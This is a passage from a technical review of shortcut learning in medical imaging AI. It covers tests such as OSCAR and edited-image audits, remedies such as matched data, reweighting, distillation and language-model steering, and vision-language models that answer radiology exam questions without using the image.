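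To try this on chest X-rays, Achara and colleagues trained test models to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 images from CheXpert. They chose the images so that 99.5% of the patients with effusion were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. The baseline model's training data had equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and effusion status. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the test models' training data more balanced.

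By contrast, the models encoded sex almost equally strongly. With the first design, a simple classifier could predict sex from the features of the most biased model with an AUC of 0.92 and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91. OSCAR therefore distinguished models that would have looked almost the same if only encoding had been measured.

OSCAR also maps how much each block contributes to the correlation. On chest X-rays the contributions were spread widely, which Achara and his co-authors think may reflect the shadow of breast tissue. In a separate test on brain scans, with Alzheimer's disease as the diagnosis and sex again as the attribute, the partial correlation was 0.89.

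A high partial correlation is evidence that two models rely on the same regions for reasons the baseline doesn't explain, though they could still be using different features within those regions. The method needs a suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and images that line up. Its significance test shuffles the blocks as if they were independent, but neighbouring blocks tend to have similar scores, so the test may make a correlation look more certain than it is. The planted link with sex was also extreme, so a real dataset with a 60–40 split would be a harder test.

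### Editing the disease out, or in

Unlike correlations between maps, edits to an image can prove that a cue affects a diagnosis, as DeGrave's team showed by swapping markers by hand. Their automatic method, CycleGAN, changed the lungs and the markers together. Newer image generators offer more control over what changes.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To edit an X-ray, their program adds noise to it and then removes the noise again, guided by a text prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which is how radiologists describe a normal chest X-ray. The user marks an area to edit and an area to keep. At each step, the program's estimate of the noise to remove is

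*ε* = *ε*₀ + *m* × *w* × (*ε*₁ − *ε*₀),

where *ε*₀ is the estimate without the prompt and *ε*₁ is the estimate with it. The mask *m* is 1 inside the area to edit and 0 elsewhere, so the prompt affects only that area. The weight *w*, set to 15, makes the effect strong enough to remove the disease completely. After each step the program restores the area to keep. Without such masks, a prompt to remove a disease may also remove markers or tubes, because the generator has learned that they occur together.

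The team tested a COVID-19 classifier trained only on infected patients from Valencia and uninfected patients from Boston. They edited the signs of COVID-19 out of the Valencia images and left the areas without those signs unchanged. After discarding poor edits, they had 2,774 images that a sound classifier should label as uninfected. They also tested a second classifier, trained on infected and uninfected patients from Valencia.

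| Training data | Accuracy on real images from both sources | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia and Boston | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Valencia only | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The first classifier still called about 95% of the edited images infected, so its positive results hardly depended on the disease the team had removed. The second classifier served as a control, because its accuracy should also have fallen if the edits had left disease behind or made the images look strange. The test shows that the first classifier used something other than the visible disease, but it doesn't show whether that was the markers, the contrast or the framing of the image.

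Cooke and colleagues added disease to healthy X-rays to look for a different kind of shortcut. Many chest X-ray models score several diseases at once, and sick patients often have more than one. A model might therefore learn that any sign of illness makes every disease more likely. The team edited the images with their tool RoentMod, which combines an existing X-ray generator, RoentGen, with a general image-editing program.

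Two radiologists, one of them still in training, checked 800 edited images. They judged 93% realistic, and for six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules. For each healthy patient, the researchers made six edited images, each showing one disease, and ran these and the original through four publicly available models. Because the models' probabilities were not directly comparable, the researchers converted each probability to its percentile among that model's probabilities for the whole dataset.

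In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. In ElixrB, a Google foundation model, adding other diseases raised the scores for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these increases may be correct. The radiologists found an enlarged heart, which nobody had asked for, in 92% of the images with added edema and in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases, so a model would be right to give those images a higher score for an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the models' outputs with how often the radiologists had seen each combination.

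The generator could also have affected the scores. When Zhang's team ran their contrast detective on real X-rays and RoentGen's synthetic ones, the AUC was 0.05, so it separated the two almost perfectly but in reverse order. RoentMod uses the same generator, so its edited images may differ from the originals in contrast as well as disease. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to people could distort the test. Their radiologists also saw no real images for comparison, which may have made the realism ratings too high. A useful control would be to run each original through the same program with a prompt for a normal X-ray and measure how much the scores change.

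### Explanations or more testing

These results are relevant to the dispute over whether hospitals should use diagnostic models whose conclusions cannot be explained. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that a diagnostic model should be highly intelligible. A doctor can check by eye whether a program has outlined the heart correctly, but cannot check a diagnosis this way. Doctors who don't understand how a model reached its conclusion will probably fall back on their own judgement. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanation methods after revisiting the criticisms of them.

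*Beware explanations from AI in health care* opposes requiring explanations from medical AI. Many of the AI devices that American regulators have cleared use deep networks that nobody can interpret directly, so such a rule would mean adding a second method, such as a saliency map, to explain the network after the fact. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, challenge the expectation that such methods will make decisions transparent and earn health workers' trust. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that trust can even be a problem, because a map that matches a doctor's intuition may hide a model's weaknesses.

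The alternative to explaining a model is to judge it by its results. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review of imaging models for cancer treatment, argues that a model can be useful without a full explanation if it is safe, gives reliable probabilities and performs well on outside data.

The evidence on shortcuts supports the critics of mandatory explanations. In Adebayo's experiments, explanation maps missed real shortcuts and suggested false ones, so a map attached to each diagnosis would give a doctor little protection. But good results on external data aren't enough either. The COVID-19 audio classifier passed other demanding tests before matching participants showed that it depended on symptoms. Testing by subgroup can find such problems, but only if someone thinks of the right subgroup.

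Explanation methods can suggest which cues to test. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should be used to audit systems for flaws and biases. It makes more sense to use them this way during development, and to require developers to publish matched or edited-image tests of the cues they suspect, than to require an explanation for every patient.

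### Choosing tests for a chest drain

Suppose an emergency department wants a classifier to detect pneumothorax, but its doctors suspect that the model relies on chest drains. The table shows what they could learn from the main tests.

| Test | Likely result if the model relies on drains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| External test | Little or no drop | Other hospitals use drains too |
| Saliency map | Drain highlighted | The drain may lie next to the collapsed lung, and the highlight may be a false alarm |
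| OSCAR | Uncertain | Drains are in different places in different patients |
| Subgroup test | False alarms with drains, missed cases without them | Some combinations are rare |
| Edited images | Positive result after an edit removes the pneumothorax but keeps the drain | The edits need checking |

The subgroup test is a good first check for doctors because it uses real patients and doesn't require access to the model's internals. It involves counting four groups: patients with and without a pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. The group with a drain but no pneumothorax is likely to be small. In CANDID-PTX, a dataset that Pérez-García and colleagues used, it made up about 1% of the images, and the test set had only 16 examples. If a model gave false alarms for 8 of those 16, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 28% to 72%.

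Editing images can enlarge this group. Pérez-García and his co-authors removed the pneumothorax from images in the dataset but kept the drains. After discarding poor edits, they had 628 images. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was 93.3% accurate on the real test images but only 17.9% accurate on the edited ones, so it still reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of them. Accuracy fell less, from 93.7% to 81.7%, for another model that had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. This smaller drop suggests that flaws in the edits were not the main reason for the first model's failure, although they may have contributed.

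That experiment measures false alarms, but missed cases are more dangerous in an emergency department. The doctors would therefore also want the reverse edit, which removes the drain and keeps the pneumothorax. The model depends on the drain if its score falls sharply after this edit but much less when the same program erases a similar-sized area elsewhere in the image. Developers who can retrain the model many times could also run Brown's shortcut test, with the drain as the attribute.

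The last check should again use real X-rays, this time from patients not yet treated for their pneumothorax. The doctors should compare these with X-rays from treated patients whose pneumothorax is about the same size, so that size doesn't explain any difference. If the model misses many more of the untreated cases, it isn't suitable for the emergency department, whatever its overall AUC.

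## How shortcuts are removed or prevented

Once tests show that a model relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain, developers can change the data, the training method or both. Their options depend on what they know about the shortcut and on whether the data include any patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Method | What developers need | If the shortcut and the diagnosis always occur together |
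|---|---|---|
| Matched data collection | Control over which patients to include | Prevents the problem |
| Quality control and cropping | The kind of cue, or where disease appears | Remove only the cues they target |
| Reweighting and group DRO | A shortcut label for every training image | Fail |
| Adversarial removal and disentanglement | A shortcut label for every training image | Fail |
| Distillation from a teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut | Can work |
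| Steering by a language model | Medical knowledge, and some images that break the pattern | Can work |

### Collecting matched patients

The most direct remedy is to collect images of patients with and without the disease at the same hospitals during the same months. Both groups are then imaged with the same machines, software and styles of marker, so these no longer indicate the diagnosis. Developers don't have to guess which of them a network would have used. Zhang and colleagues used data of this kind from Henry Ford Health.

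Even within one hospital, staff can X-ray infected and uninfected patients differently. Suppose 60% of a hospital's 500 infected patients were too ill to stand and had their X-rays in bed, compared with 20% of its 2,000 uninfected patients. A classifier that recognised only bedside X-rays would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.70. The developers could remove this shortcut by choosing 300 uninfected patients X-rayed in bed and 200 X-rayed standing, to match the infected group. The AUC of the bedside cue would drop to 0.50, but 1,500 images would go unused.

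*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites the published version of DeGrave's audit as evidence that careful data selection can improve performance on outside data, even when it shrinks the dataset. When a disease's treatment is visible on X-rays, developers also need X-rays taken before treatment, which choosing the right hospitals doesn't guarantee.

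### Checking images before training

Developers who must use existing collections can at least remove the cues they know about. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free program that evens out brightness, corrects rotated images, crops empty borders, paints over printed text and flags images that a person should review or exclude. Its developers used five collections of X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries and kept three of the collections for testing.

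AutoQC removed all the text and markers from 88.5% of the test X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5%, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because it misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation. The brightness correction also reduced the differences between manufacturers' images. The check for poor quality had a sensitivity of only 34%, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels.

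The program examines the images themselves because their stored records are often incomplete. One field meant to describe the view did so for only 56.5% of the X-rays, and using it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of those.

The team trained networks to classify the view of an X-ray, to test whether removing text from the images changes what a network learns. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when text was removed from the test images, probably because it had been relying on that text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained any. The team did not run this comparison for diagnosing disease, where it would matter more.

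### Cropping to the lungs

Even when developers don't know what shortcut a model is taking, they may know where the disease should appear and can delete the rest of the image. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), one network outlined the lungs and the program deleted everything outside them. Other networks then classified the X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The 2,678 images came from eight sources, including the COVID-19 Image Data Collection and the RSNA challenge that COVID-Net also used.

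Teixeira and colleagues scored the networks by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1.0 for a perfect classifier. For COVID-19, the best F1 was 0.94 on whole images and 0.83 on images cropped to the lungs. The team suspects that the networks had used printed labels such as "AP Portable", which appear on the X-rays of patients too ill to stand. But cropping may also have removed some signs of disease, because the lung outlines used for cropping left out the part of the lung that overlaps the heart.

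The researchers also trained networks to identify each image's source. Cropping lowered the average F1 from 0.93 to 0.78, but RSNA images remained easy to recognise, with an F1 of 0.91. The networks may have relied partly on signs of disease, since most of the normal X-rays came from RSNA and most of the COVID-19 ones from the other collection.

Contrast and sharpness survive cropping because they affect every part of an image, including the lungs. As a simple model, suppose a hospital's software records each pixel's brightness as

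recorded brightness = *a* × true brightness + *b*,

where *a* is 1.2 at hospital A and 0.9 at hospital B. If haze is 20 units brighter than clear lung, the recorded difference is 24 units at A and 18 at B. Deleting the pixels outside the lungs changes neither number. Sharpness works the same way, because one hospital's software may draw the edges of blood vessels more crisply than another's. Developers could rescale all images to the same contrast, but haze itself changes the contrast of the lungs, so they might erase part of the disease signal too.

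Teixeira and colleagues also trained a network on cropped COVID-19 images from some sources and tested it on COVID-19 images from others. It had an AUC of 0.90, and they concluded that it was recognising the disease rather than the source. The result doesn't establish this, because the uninfected patients came from RSNA in both training and testing. A network that recognised RSNA images and called everything else COVID-19 could also have scored well. The team acknowledges that the test was not free of bias.

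Pre-training, an earlier round of training on a related task, can also direct a network towards disease. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained only to classify breast ultrasound images often gave the greatest weight to areas outside the lesion. They tried three kinds of pre-training: matching altered copies of the same image, outlining the lesion, and matching images with medical text. They report that all three directed the network's attention towards lesions and text worked best. However, they derived each text from the image's diagnosis, so it did not indicate which part of the image showed the disease. If every image of a tumour also had the same marker, the text would match the marker as well as the tumour, whereas an outline drawn by a doctor would distinguish the two.

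### Reweighting and group DRO

If developers have recorded the shortcut feature for every training image, they can give more weight to patients for whom it suggests the wrong diagnosis. In the earlier invented example, 950 of 1,000 patients had the lettering that usually went with their diagnosis and 50 did not. Counting each of those 50 patients 19 times gives both groups a weight of 950. The lettering then no longer predicts infection, and the best rule uses only the haze.

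Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

minimise over the model's weights: max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …),

where *L*₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on. Suppose a source rule gives every patient a 95% probability of the diagnosis that matches the lettering, and a lung rule gives an 80% probability of the diagnosis that matches the haze, which is right for 80% of patients in each group.

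| Rule | Loss, 950 usual patients | Loss, 50 exceptions | Average over all patients | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Lungs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it selects the source rule (0.20) over the lung rule (0.50). Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, so it selects the lung rule (0.50) over the source rule (3.00).

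A large network may get around group DRO by memorising the exceptions, the training images where the shortcut fails. The training loss on those images then drops to almost zero, even though the network still uses the shortcut on new patients. Experiments in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) suggest that group DRO can help very little when exceptions are scarce. The researchers added a small square to chest X-rays so that it usually indicated a pneumothorax. They measured the gap in sensitivity between patients whose images followed the training pattern and those whose images broke it. A gap of 0 means the square made no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model found every pneumothorax in one group and none in the other.

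| Link between square and diagnosis | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, square in a fixed place | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 95%, square in varying places | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 75%, square in a fixed place | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 75%, square in varying places | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Just Train Twice doesn't require shortcut labels. It treats the images a first model gets wrong as likely exceptions and gives them more weight when training a second model. Both methods helped somewhat with the weaker link, but neither narrowed the gap when the square was in a fixed place and the link was 95%. Boland and colleagues used the settings each method's inventors recommended and did not tune them for X-rays, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage.

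When the shortcut and the diagnosis always occur together, there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Boland and colleagues left both methods out of that comparison.

### Making the network forget the source

Adversarial removal tries to delete the shortcut from a network's features. Two small classifiers read the same features. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the source. The source classifier learns to predict as well as it can, while the rest of the network learns features that make it fail. The network's loss is

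*L* = *L*_disease − *λ* × *L*_source,

where *λ* sets how strongly training pushes the source out. Brown and colleagues used the same reversal to weaken the encoding of age in their shortcut test.

Under perfect confounding, removing the source also removes the diagnosis. If every infected patient comes from hospital A and every uninfected patient from B, the two classifiers have the same right answers. Features that predict one predict the other equally well, so *L*_source equals *L*_disease and the total is

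*L* = (1 − *λ*) × *L*_disease.

If *λ* is below 1, this is ordinary training with a smaller loss, and the shortcut stays. If *λ* is 1, the loss is always zero and the network learns nothing. If *λ* is above 1, training rewards features that make the disease unpredictable.

Feature disentanglement is less drastic. The network divides its features into two parts, *z*₁ for predicting the disease and *z*₂ for predicting the shortcut. Training adds a penalty for any statistical dependence between them:

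*L* = ½(*L*_disease + *L*_shortcut) + *λ* × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂).

The measure *D* is zero when the two parts are independent. This approach has the same weakness, because two sets of features cannot be independent if both correctly predict the same labels.

Müller and Berens compared these methods on a task where sex was the shortcut for pleural effusion. They selected X-rays from CheXpert so that 95% followed one pattern linking sex to effusion. One test set reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on sex would do badly. They also measured how often a simple classifier correctly predicted a patient's sex from the disease features; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives their results for three measures of dependence. "Rebalancing" means repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all combinations are equally common.

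| Method | AUC, reversed test | Sex read correctly from disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
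| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing as the best compromise between performance and computing needs. But on these X-rays, rebalancing alone did just as well, within the margin of error. Rebalancing alone left more information about sex in the features, but a network can encode sex without using it in its predictions. The evidence for the combined method is stronger on retinal scans where the shortcut was an artificial noise pattern. Its AUC in the reversed test there was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.74 for ordinary training.

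Rebalancing may have helped distance correlation because it makes sex and effusion independent in the training data. Without it, the network has to predict two correlated labels from uncorrelated features. The mutual-information method did well without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial removal alone got worse on the X-rays once the link between sex and effusion exceeded 90%, which fits the calculation for perfect confounding.

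Rebalancing worked much better here than group DRO did in Boland's experiments, even though both give rare groups more influence. One reason may be that Boland had fewer exceptions to train on. At a 95% link, Boland's 2,914 training images would include only about 146 exceptions, while Müller and Berens drew their training images from a pool of about 100,000 images.

The benchmark tested one known shortcut at a time, and every training image had to be labeled for that shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that a model can switch to another cue when training suppresses the first. Even when developers remove an attribute such as age, the model may lose accuracy or become less reliable for some patients.

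### Learning from a clean teacher

Boland and colleagues developed a method for cases where developers can't label every image but can assemble a small set without the shortcut. They trained a "teacher" network on this clean set, which was 20% of their data, and then a "student" network on the other 80%, which contained the shortcut. Small classifiers attached at several depths of each network predicted the disease, and training penalised the student when its predictions differed from the teacher's.

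The penalty at each depth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a student's probability *p* and a teacher's probability *q* is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

Suppose the teacher detects faint signs of a pneumothorax and gives a sick patient a probability of 0.6, while the student could give 0.99 by using the square. Using the square reduces the student's ordinary loss from 0.51 to 0.01, but adds a penalty of 0.46 at each depth where its confidence rises. The student's total loss is therefore slightly lower than if it agreed with the teacher when the penalty applies at one depth, but higher when it applies at two or more.

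The experiments fit this calculation. When a square in a fixed place always accompanied a pneumothorax, matching the teacher only at the final output gave an AUC of 0.64. Matching the intermediate layers as well gave an AUC of 0.75 and reduced the gap in sensitivity from 1.00 to 0.08. This method worked less well against faint noise spread over the whole image, leaving a gap of 0.38.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from a Boston hospital that had contributed no training images. The table gives the AUCs for models trained on data in which the shortcut perfectly predicted the label.

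| Shortcut planted in training | Ordinary training | Training with a teacher | Ordinary training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Square in varying places | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The teacher works even when the shortcut perfectly matches the diagnosis in the student's training data, because its clean images show the disease without the shortcut. But the clean images must also be free of shortcuts that nobody planted. Boland's teacher learned from images without the planted noise or squares, but CheXpert also contains images with chest drains, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance on CheXpert fell when the researchers excluded those images. If drains are common in the clean set too, the teacher can pass that shortcut on to the student.

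### Steering with a language model

Doctors know what a chest drain is for, so they can tell that it is a treatment without seeing untreated patients. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to supply this kind of knowledge. Their training set had 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so a model could not use the labels to tell the disease from its treatment.

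1. The team used RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network, to summarise each image as 768 numbers, and did not retrain it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks such summaries down into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. This makes each feature easier to interpret.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated the images with a pneumothorax from those without. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 rated each from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It had no drain labels. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8, including ones that responded to drains, heart-monitor wires, printed text and image borders.
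3. They used these features to rank 600 X-rays by how many suspicious cues they seemed to contain. They then compared high-ranking and low-ranking images with the same diagnosis. The average difference gave a direction *v*, the way the 768 numbers change when suspicious cues are present.
4. They trained a final layer to detect a pneumothorax, with a penalty for relying on that direction.

In the simplest version of the penalty, the loss is

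*L* = *L*_disease + *λ*(*w* · *v*)²,

where *w* is the list of weights in the final layer and *w* · *v* measures how much the log odds change along *v*.

Suppose a simplified model has only two features, a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the log odds start at −3. In the training images, the features are either both present or both absent. One final layer adds 3 for each feature, and another adds 0 for the drain and 6 for the lung edge. Both layers give log odds of 3 when the features are present and −3 when they are absent, so they fit the labels equally well. If *v* points along the drain feature, the penalty is 9*λ* for the first layer and 0 for the second, so training favours the second. For an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, the first layer gives a probability of 50% and the second gives 95%.

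The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and the researchers reported accuracy in the worst of the four groups. A final layer trained in the ordinary way scored 33.3%, and one trained on data with all four combinations in equal numbers scored 56.0%. Several versions of the steering method matched or exceeded 56.0%, especially when the team steered away from eight directions instead of one. Using eight directions may have helped because drains enter the chest at different angles, or because the language model had found several shortcuts.

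These results are promising, but 56% accuracy is far from clinically useful, since random guessing would be right about 50% of the time in every group. The worst group had 25 patients, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 73%.

The method also needed information that the language model did not supply. The 600 X-rays used to find the direction included equal numbers of all four combinations, so half of them broke the pattern in the training set. Assembling such a set requires drain labels, even though the language model didn't see them. The researchers also used validation images with drain labels to choose the strength of the penalty. A developer whose data had no exceptions to the pattern would have neither set of images. A language model could also wrongly classify an unfamiliar but real sign of disease as spurious, and training would then steer the classifier away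 from it.

The researchers left RAD-DINO unchanged, so it could not adapt to avoid the penalty. In separate experiments on birds, Fel and colleagues retrained a whole network and found that training sometimes moved information about the background to a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from about 85% to 95%.

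### Results at unfamiliar hospitals

Among the remedies, matched data collection has the best evidence of working at hospitals that contributed no training images. Zhang's Henry Ford model did about as well on three outside collections as on its internal test, while the model trained on COVIDx lost most of its advantage over guessing. The two training sets also differed in other ways, such as how ill the patients were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching. Zech's experiment with equal pneumonia rates at both training hospitals also supports matching, but its outside test had few positive images.

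Distillation has the strongest result of the training methods because Boland and colleagues tested it on images from another institution. But that test shows only that distillation can undo the harm from a shortcut the researchers had planted. Müller and Berens tested their methods on rearranged images from the same collections, as did Fel and colleagues in the chest-drain experiment. These tests can show whether a model has stopped using one known cue, but not whether it works on a new hospital's machines and patients. When Yang and colleagues tested fairness corrections on outside data, the improvements often did not carry over.

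Boland and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Ahmed and colleagues that is closer to ordinary practice. Ahmed and colleagues combined cropping, rotation and brightness correction in a pneumonia model, and found that biases in the training data influenced the model less, both on images from outside sources and on images like those it was trained on. People who know which shortcuts to expect have to adapt these steps to each disease.

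In a more convincing trial, researchers would start with a shortcut that arose naturally, such as the chest drain, and train two models on the same images, one with the remedy and one without it. They would then compare the models at several new hospitals, on patients who had not yet been treated.

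## Models that answer without using the image

Cropping, reweighting and the other remedies change what a model takes from an image, so they don't help if the model can answer without it. That can happen with vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which take images and text as input and reply in text.

In a typical design, an image network turns the scan into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. The language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Further training rewards it for correct answers to questions about images, regardless of the evidence behind those answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suspect that models learn to ignore the image when their knowledge of language is enough to answer the question.

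The COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts in the X-ray images. A vision-language model can instead answer from the wording of the question, and much of the knowledge it uses to do so is medically sound. Better-matched X-rays would not prevent this, because the shortcut doesn't depend on the image.

### A question that needs no X-ray

Suppose an exam includes this question: A tall, thin 22-year-old man suddenly developed chest pain and shortness of breath this morning. He has no fever or cough. What does his chest X-ray show?

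- A. Pneumothorax on the right
- B. Pneumothorax on the left
- C. Pleural effusion on the right
- D. Pneumonia on the right
- E. An enlarged heart

The history suggests a pneumothorax, which can occur without an injury in tall, thin young men. Without fever or cough, pneumonia is less likely. That leaves A and B. Examiners often write wrong options by changing one detail of the right one, and A shares its disease with B and its side with C and D, so A is the better guess.

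If the history makes a pneumothorax 80% likely and the pattern of the options makes the right side 75% likely, a model that chose A without the X-ray would be correct 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75), compared with 20% for random guessing.

### Withholding the image

The simplest experiment is to ask the same questions with and without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with image-based questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the image for four of the six models tested.

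| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 image-dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 → 83 | 81 → 68 | 66 → 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 → 75 | 80 → 65 | 67 → 37 |
| o3 | 85 → 83 | 81 → 67 | 62 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 70 → 69 | 67 → 37 | 46 → 3 |

Most of the JAMA questions can evidently be answered without their images. On the 175 selected questions, where guessing would get 20% right, GPT-5 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing when it had to answer without the images. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer without the image, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

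Newer models have replaced these four, but the pattern persists. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 286 questions with images from Polish exams for medical specialists. In 140 of the questions, the text contained almost no clinical information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the nine, answered 74% of these correctly with the image and 54% without it. On the other 146 questions, it scored 84% with the image and 81% without it.

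GPT-5.6 Sol may have already seen some of the questions, because the exam centre publishes them after the exam. The researchers checked for memorised questions and found little sign of them, but they ran this check only on a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano.

How many questions can be answered from the text alone also depends on the model. *PathoJev* (2026) describes a pathology system in two sizes, both of which scored about 95% on the PathVQA benchmark with images. Without images, the smaller version scored 62% and the larger one 86%. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), which tested still smaller models on four benchmarks including PathVQA, concluded that very few of the questions could be solved from the text. A benchmark that seems to require images when tested with a small model may therefore be easy for a larger one to answer without them.

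Asadi and colleagues summarise such results as a "mirage score", the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the average was 70–80% for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and 50% by guessing at random without it, its mirage score is 71%, even though all its accuracy above chance came from the image.

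In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It could not have used the X-rays, so the questions and answer options must have contained clues to many of the answers. The model could have learned these clues from its training questions, so the result does not show that the other models relied on them.

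### Reordering and replacing the options

Gu and colleagues changed the answer options of the 175 image-dependent questions to find out what the models relied on. When they reordered the options, GPT-5's score without images fell from 38% to 32%, a difference of ten questions. The score of another model, o4-mini, did not change, so this is weak evidence that models rely on the position of an answer.

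Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. The researchers substituted options from unrelated questions, one at a time, and kept the correct answer.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 66% |
| 1 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 29% | 74% |
| 3 | 24% | 86% |
| 4 | 20% | 91% |

Unrelated options are easier to rule out with the image, so the score rises. Without the image, the score falls to chance, which suggests that the original wrong options had helped GPT-5 find the right one, as B, C and D did in the invented question. The fall also counts against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised each answer should still have recognised it among unrelated options, unless it had memorised the options as a set.

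Models can sometimes choose the right answer from the options alone, without the question. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the five options, it answered 43% of Pokrywka and colleagues' text-only questions correctly. One of their image questions shows how this can work. It asks which statement about a patient's head scan is false. Four of the statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, and the fifth gives the usual cause of a different kind of bleeding. Someone who knows the subject can spot the odd one out without seeing the scan or the question.

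In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 text-only exam questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old models.

Bedi and her co-authors argue that a model which truly reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the reasoning differs somewhat, because choosing a familiar diagnosis only requires finding it more likely than the alternatives, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every alternative. The new questions may therefore be harder for people too, and the study didn't test any. Llama's large drop is still hard to reconcile with its original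 score, which suggested that it knew the right answers.

### Swapping the image

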